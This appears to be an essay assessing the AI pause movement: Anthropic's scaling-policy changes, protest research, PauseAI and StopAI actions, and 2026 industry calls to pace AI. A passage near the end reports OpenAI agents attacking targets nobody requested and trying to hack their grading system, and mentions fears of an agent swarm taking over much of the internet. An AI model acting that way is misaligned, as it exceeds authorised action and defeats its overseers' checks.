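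Anthropic's restrictions always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen them only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly malicious developer racing towards catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. Many people nevertheless took the policy as a binding promise, and Anthropic did not correct them.

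In version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptably low. It also turned many of its stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. The policy keeps two cases in which the company will delay development. Both concern "highly capable" models, defined for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

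- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument about its own. Anthropic will then delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

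That leaves out the situation that worries people most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation. It did keep its existing safeguards, and it now publishes regular reports on its models' risks. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

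In November, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first stage of training, from that month to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei might extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.

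Anthropic dropped the promise for almost exactly the reason Hubinger's reader had predicted. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky (2026), who had joined Anthropic and led the rewriting, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought that under the old rules staff would constantly have had to argue that a model was below the dangerous threshold or had sufficient safeguards, because the consequences of admitting otherwise were so severe.

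Here, a voluntary policy written by insiders caused much the same distortion that the anonymous researcher expected from public pressure. Any standard with a heavy penalty gives people a reason to appear to have met it. The researcher's main objection is still a reason for campaigners to be careful about what they ask for, but it is a weaker reason to prefer insider work to campaigning.

### Which approach has achieved more?

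Karnofsky argued about this with a critic of RSPs in 2026, after version 3 came out but before the autumn's pause bill and the surge in PauseAI's membership. The critic compared the effort people had put into RSPs with their effort on direct regulation and slowing AI down. Karnofsky answered that attempts to slow AI had gained little traction of any kind. He said that testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards had changed how companies behaved, and he saw significant elements of the idea in California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

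The critic said progress on direct regulation was "not great, but also not terrible", since political support takes years to build, and doubted that RSPs would contribute much to future laws. The critic also suggested that most of Anthropic's safety work had centered on its RSP, which would have made the policy a very expensive experiment. When Karnofsky disputed this, the critic lowered the estimate to 15–20% of the company's work.

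Judging by the laws passed by then, Karnofsky had the stronger argument. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and say the frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But these successes are smaller than Hubinger had hoped. Karnofsky has acknowledged that no government has come close to requiring either a pause under set conditions or specific ambitious safeguards. The insiders' strategy did not produce a pause either, so campaigners have to achieve better side effects than it did.

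The comparison also assumes that each approach would have done as well without the other. Karnofsky recalls that RSPs appeared when the prospects for strict regulation looked best, a few months after Bengio, Hinton and others had first warned publicly of catastrophe. Bengio had signed the pause letter. Companies may have been more willing to adopt voluntary rules because they expected mandatory ones. If so, the campaigners deserve some of the credit for RSPs, though nobody has measured how much.

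### Hype and distraction

Some researchers who study the harms of existing AI objected to the 2023 letter for different reasons. The letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, published a reply within days. They thought that talk of powerful digital minds made the companies' products sound more impressive than they were and drew attention away from the people already being harmed. They pointed to exploited workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and label what their systems produced.

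In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three survey experiments testing whether warnings of extinction distract people from AI's present harms. They showed 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they saw.

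This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that a person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's risks. But newspapers have a fixed number of pages and legislatures have a limited number of days, so warnings of extinction could crowd out hearings on biased software even if no voter became less concerned about it. An experiment with headlines cannot detect that. Investors who hear that a product might end the world may also conclude that it is worth a lot of money, and Hoes and Gilardi did not test this complaint about hype.

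Elmore wants a broad coalition, and people angry about present harms are obvious recruits. The anonymous researcher agreed that many communities wanted to stop the big AI companies, but expected them to ask for measures quite different from those that would make advanced AI safe. This difference matters more if no pause comes, because a pause would satisfy both groups for a while, but rules on labelling or copyright would satisfy only the people angry about present harms.

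### The case from industry

Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent so many deaths. His objection is mainly to slowing down, but a campaign can slow a technology without winning a ban. Frightened voters make permits harder to get, and a hospital may put off buying a useful system that its patients distrust. Some opponents of AI hope for this kind of slowdown. In reply to Karnofsky's 2023 essay, one argued that moral stigma could shut the industry down for decades without any formal regulation. Another reader agreed, compared the method to campaigns against genetically modified food, and guessed that AI would end up like nuclear fission, "not worth the hassle".

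Elmore welcomes delay, so she and Andreessen disagree more about whether a successful campaign would be good than about what it would do. As an invented example, if advanced AI would save a million lives a year and campaigning delayed it by a month, about 83,000 people would die as a result. With 8 billion people alive, the campaign would make up for those deaths if it lowered the probability of human extinction by a little over 0.001 percentage points, or one chance in 100,000. Anyone who takes the danger seriously will think that easy to achieve. But if campaigning raised the probability by the same amount, perhaps by discrediting a useful safety law, it would do as much harm as the month's delay.

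A campaign might also delay the wrong kinds of AI. Stigma attaches most easily to products people can see, such as a chatbot in a school or a diagnostic tool in a clinic, while companies train frontier models out of sight. The campaign could then deprive the public of some of AI's benefits without reducing the main danger. Campaigners can reduce that risk by aiming only at frontier AI, as the 2023 letter did.

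In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen also compared AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers because it made them rich. He argued that sincere campaigners spread fear about AI, which large AI companies use to obtain licensing rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. This argument fits a campaign that never wins a pause particularly well, because the companies can still get the rules they want. In October 2025 David Sacks, then at the White House, similarly accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering".

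Big AI companies can use public alarm for their own purposes even though PauseAI wants to stop them first, because PauseAI does not write the laws. How much the laws protect these companies from competition depends largely on which developers they cover. Anthropic itself recommends sparing smaller developers from unnecessary paperwork. A law that applies only to the very largest training runs does little to keep out a start-up, at least until the start-up is big enough to compete at the frontier.

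## What protest research and the political record show

Elmore expects a radical demand to make milder ones look reasonable, while her critics expect it to discredit them. Researchers have tested versions of both predictions, mostly on climate and animal campaigns. They have found that radicals can help moderate groups, but have found much less evidence that radicals help the policies those groups want.

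### Radical tactics and radical demands

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, is the study most directly relevant to PauseAI. It reports two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with a total of 2,772 participants. People supported a moderate group more when its movement also had a radical wing, even though the moderate group's description stayed the same. The group seemed less extreme next to the radicals, so people identified with it more. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but a radical agenda did not.

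PauseAI combines a radical demand with lawful tactics, so if this result holds for AI, its radicalism doesn't help moderates. But the experiments measured support for organisations, and Elmore's argument is mostly about laws. A senator choosing between a licensing bill and a ban compares the two demands directly, whereas someone deciding whether to support an animal charity has less reason to do so.

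Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, also defined radicals by their methods. Their 485 British participants read an invented news article about two groups protesting against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. When the second group harassed people and injured a guard, average support for the peaceful group was 4.12 on a seven-point scale, against 3.36 when both groups were peaceful, a difference of half a standard deviation. A second experiment, with 455 Americans and a dispute over fracking, found no significant gain for the peaceful group overall, though it gained about half a point among participants who sympathised strongly with the environmental cause. Support for the radical group was lower when the other group was peaceful (1.91) than when both were violent (2.70).

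The best evidence from a real campaign concerns Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that disrupted the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, commissioned YouGov to survey the same 1,415 people before and after the disruption. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, by 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness.

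The effect is small. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, so even if all of the association is causal, the protests added about 0.02 points to average support for Friends of the Earth. Average support rose by 0.06 points in total, so something else probably caused most of the rise. The UN climate conference COP27 was under way at the time, and people who followed the news closely would have heard more about both the conference and the protests. Social Change Lab replied that if COP27 explained the association, growing awareness should also have been associated with growing support for climate policies, and it wasn't.

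That reply defends the effect on Friends of the Earth but weakens the larger argument, because for a campaign that will never win its main demand, support for milder policies matters more than the popularity of a moderate charity. Support for climate policies did rise during the fortnight, but the survey gives no evidence that hearing more about Just Stop Oil caused the rise. If anything, greater awareness of the group was associated with slightly lower support, though the association was too weak to distinguish from chance. There were also signs of polarization. Among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth, those who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies more, while among people who didn't identify with it, those who knew more tended to support them less.

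Field studies of violence are even less encouraging. Dasch and colleagues cite research finding that a riot during anti-austerity protests in Barcelona reduced support for the movement, and that environmental sabotage reduced the Green Party's vote nearby. They also cite an opposite result from the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, where a nearby mix of violent and peaceful protest was associated with more support among conservatives for the protesters' main policy goals.

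### What carries over to AI

None of these experiments or surveys was about AI. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments come closer, but they tested warnings of catastrophe, not protests.

The climate results depend on the public being able to tell radicals from moderates. More than nine in ten of Social Change Lab's respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth is decades old. Few people could say how PauseAI differs from StopAI or from a research institute in Berkeley. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks that confusion will hurt the moderates. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes his warning that popular campaigning exposes reasonable organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters".

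Climate groups also broadly agree that they want less warming. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that this shared goal holds their varied movement together, and wondered whether people worried about copyright, jobs and extinction could ever agree on one. AI campaigners may also have less time. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, but Parliament abolished the trade two decades after the main committee was founded, which is too long for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

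Rogers's most useful example is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group declared that its direct action had failed. Social Change Lab still credits it with raising the profile of home insulation enough for more moderate organisations to win real policy changes. Pause advocates hope for something very similar if no pause comes. But few people opposed home insulation, an obvious milder policy was ready to adopt, and the group drew attention by breaking the law, which PauseAI refuses to do.

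### StopAI's blockades

StopAI is the closest thing the campaign has to a radical flank of the kind the experiments tested. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 after taking part in PauseAI. In *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Elmore says she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law. In autumn 2024, according to StopAI, the two men blocked an entrance to OpenAI's offices twice and the road outside once. They planned to plead necessity, arguing that the blockades were justified because OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone.

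The case that went furthest arose from a protest on 22 February 2025. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* reports that protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police offered to let them continue on the pavement a few feet away, but they refused. In 2026 a jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher in her late sixties, on four misdemeanour charges. Stuart Russell had testified as an expert witness for the defence.

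The judge dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on free-speech grounds and sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The sentence brought some publicity, including Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026).

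It is doubtful that the blockades have helped. About 20 people came to hear Kaufmyn announce her sentence, and Gazetteer SF observed that StopAI had struggled to gain traction in San Francisco even as public anger about AI grew. Kaufmyn said the group was shifting its focus from company executives to the city's legislators. Michael Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, defends more confrontational protest because companies can ignore a crowd that goes home after a day. That is true, but protests must do more than get attention, and too few people knew about the blockades for anyone to measure a flank effect like Just Stop Oil's.

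### Threats and an attack

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after callers warned the police that Kirchner had threatened to go to its offices and murder people. Days earlier he had allegedly assaulted another StopAI leader and talked of abandoning nonviolence. StopAI had removed him, and he was still missing the following April. PauseAI's American branch also condemned violence, but in a statement quoted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* it acknowledged organising a protest with him in February 2024, before StopAI existed. A reader of that discussion objected that StopAI's response had included the words "We WILL win" on a day when hundreds of people feared for their safety.

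On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He had joined PauseAI's public Discord chat server about two years earlier. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said that he had posted 34 messages, none explicitly calling for violence, and had never held a role or attended an event. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. StopAI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told that it would. Anthony Aguirre also condemned the attack, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

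Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both groups, told Goldman that telling anxious young people they face imminent extinction can radicalize them even if nobody mentions violence. But PauseAI argues that frightened people are more dangerous without a peaceful organisation to join. Each could be right about some people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of campaign groups, and warned that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment.

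The attack does not seem to have made the public more relaxed about AI. Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast both in a Pew poll two months before the attack and in a YouGov poll a few weeks after it. The pollsters asked different questions, so the results can't show that the attack had no effect. Neither poll measured the campaigners' reputation, which was most at risk.

### Lobbying and a wider coalition

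ControlAI campaigns without crowds or disruption, by privately briefing British parliamentarians on the risk of extinction. By December 2025 more than 100 members had publicly backed binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This is good evidence that campaigners can talk frankly about extinction to mainstream politicians without being dismissed. But ControlAI was asking them to back regulation that the Labour government had already promised in 2024, and ministers had still not introduced a bill by December 2025. Backbenchers risk little by signing, and we can't tell from the campaign how the same people would have responded to a request for a pause.

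In America the campaign has grown by attracting people with other worries about AI. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that protesters in 50 cities and on college campuses joined a walkout to "Freeze AI" on 20 October 2026. Irreplaceable, a non-profit launched that August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, organised the walkout. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen and the climate group Sunrise Movement. Few of these organisations had been part of the AI safety movement. Despite the breadth of the coalition, only about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI. One of their signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

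*Irreplaceable* compares the walkout with the nuclear freeze campaign, which brought a million people to New York's Central Park in June 1982. The comparison fits a pause that is never enacted, because the superpowers never adopted the freeze but agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles. In November 1981, however, seven months before the rally, President Reagan had proposed eliminating those missiles, so historians have the same trouble separating the campaign's influence from other causes.

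### The companies change their position

The largest apparent shift of 2026 came from the AI companies. In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Anthropic said that the world would be better off with a way to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. It expected to slow or stop its own work if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic was asking for the means to carry out an industry-wide pause, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described it as urging the pause itself. Developers would need to agree on what would start and end a pause and who would decide. They would also need ways to check that the others had stopped, and Anthropic pointed out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

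In late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to use the tools yet. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and said that companies must slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. He proposed that companies in democratic countries then coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and afterwards try to coordinate globally. He stressed that this did not mean halting training. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent AI from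 fully taking over its own development. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits were great and he believed AI could be built safely. This position was less favourable to a pause than Anthropic's statement in June.

This pattern, in which a powerful insider endorses the milder measure while rejecting the radical one, is consistent with a positive radical flank effect. It could also have arisen without any influence from the campaigners.

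### Why did they change?

AI's progress best explains the timing. In June Anthropic based its argument mainly on its own figures. It reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its products and systems, and that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months. The July letter is also about automated research, and several signatories gave the speed of progress as their reason for signing. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years testing what AI systems can do, called the recent pace "a shock". In September Amodei named AI's growing ability to build its successors as the first of two things that had changed his mind.

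The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The incident's usual name suggests that the AI company Hugging Face was one of them. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. A caption in ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) placed the July letter after a security incident at OpenAI, so incidents may have encouraged people to sign, although the letter's text doesn't mention one. Anthropic's June statement did not rest on an incident. Incidents did not start the calls, but they probably made them stronger and more urgent.

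Commercial interest is hard to dismiss as a motive for the companies' proposals. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before its June statement, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow. A company in the lead gains if everyone slows down together, and Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage. But this doesn't explain why senior scientists at rival companies signed the July letter, or why Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. Self-interest explains the terms of the proposals, especially the insistence that rivals slow down too, better than it explains the decision to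 make them.

Direct evidence is weakest for public pressure. Amodei gave two reasons in September, and neither was the public's mood. He mentioned the 2023 letter only to say that a pause had "made little sense back then", since models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. But he would have little reason to credit people who protest outside his offices, so his account doesn't settle the matter. The dates are more informative. Irreplaceable's launch, the surge in PauseAI's membership and the walkout all came after Anthropic's June statement. Sanders and Casar announced their bill nine days before Amodei's September essay, so Congress could have influenced that essay but not the first two calls. The walkout's organisers then quoted Amodei and Altman to support their demand, so some of the influence ran from the companies to the campaign.

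The smaller campaign of 2023 to 2025 could still have made it easier for insiders to speak. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Tegmark had claimed a similar purpose for the pause letter three years earlier. But Stephanie Chan of Google pointed to prominent AI leaders, including Demis Hassabis, who already supported having the ability to slow down. Insiders seem to have been encouraged mostly by other insiders. Pause advocacy may have contributed, but no one involved in these calls credits it, and progress in AI would probably have led to similar calls anyway.

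### Did the predicted harms appear?

Elmore conceded in 2023 that companies might react to protests by shutting out independent testers. Anthropic has done the opposite, and by November outside evaluators had begun working inside the company. OpenAI and StopAI ended up in court, but they were never going to cooperate. Industry has organised against regulation, though. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend supporting candidates who favour AI and opposing those who don't. Transformer describes the network's target as opponents of a "pro-AI agenda", which includes supporters of far milder measures than a pause, so pause campaigners are not solely to blame for the industry's response.

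The prediction of polarization has held up better. Felix de Simone of PauseAI's American branch said in 2025 that the movement had to avoid becoming partisan, as climate change had, "at all costs". A year later the movement's most prominent bill came from Sanders and Casar, both on the left of Congress, and most of the walkout's best-known partners were progressive groups. AP-NORC's poll found a gap between Democrats and Republicans before the walkout, so the walkout can't have caused it. But the walkout could easily widen that gap, which would give a Republican who might vote for outside audits of frontier AI another reason not to.
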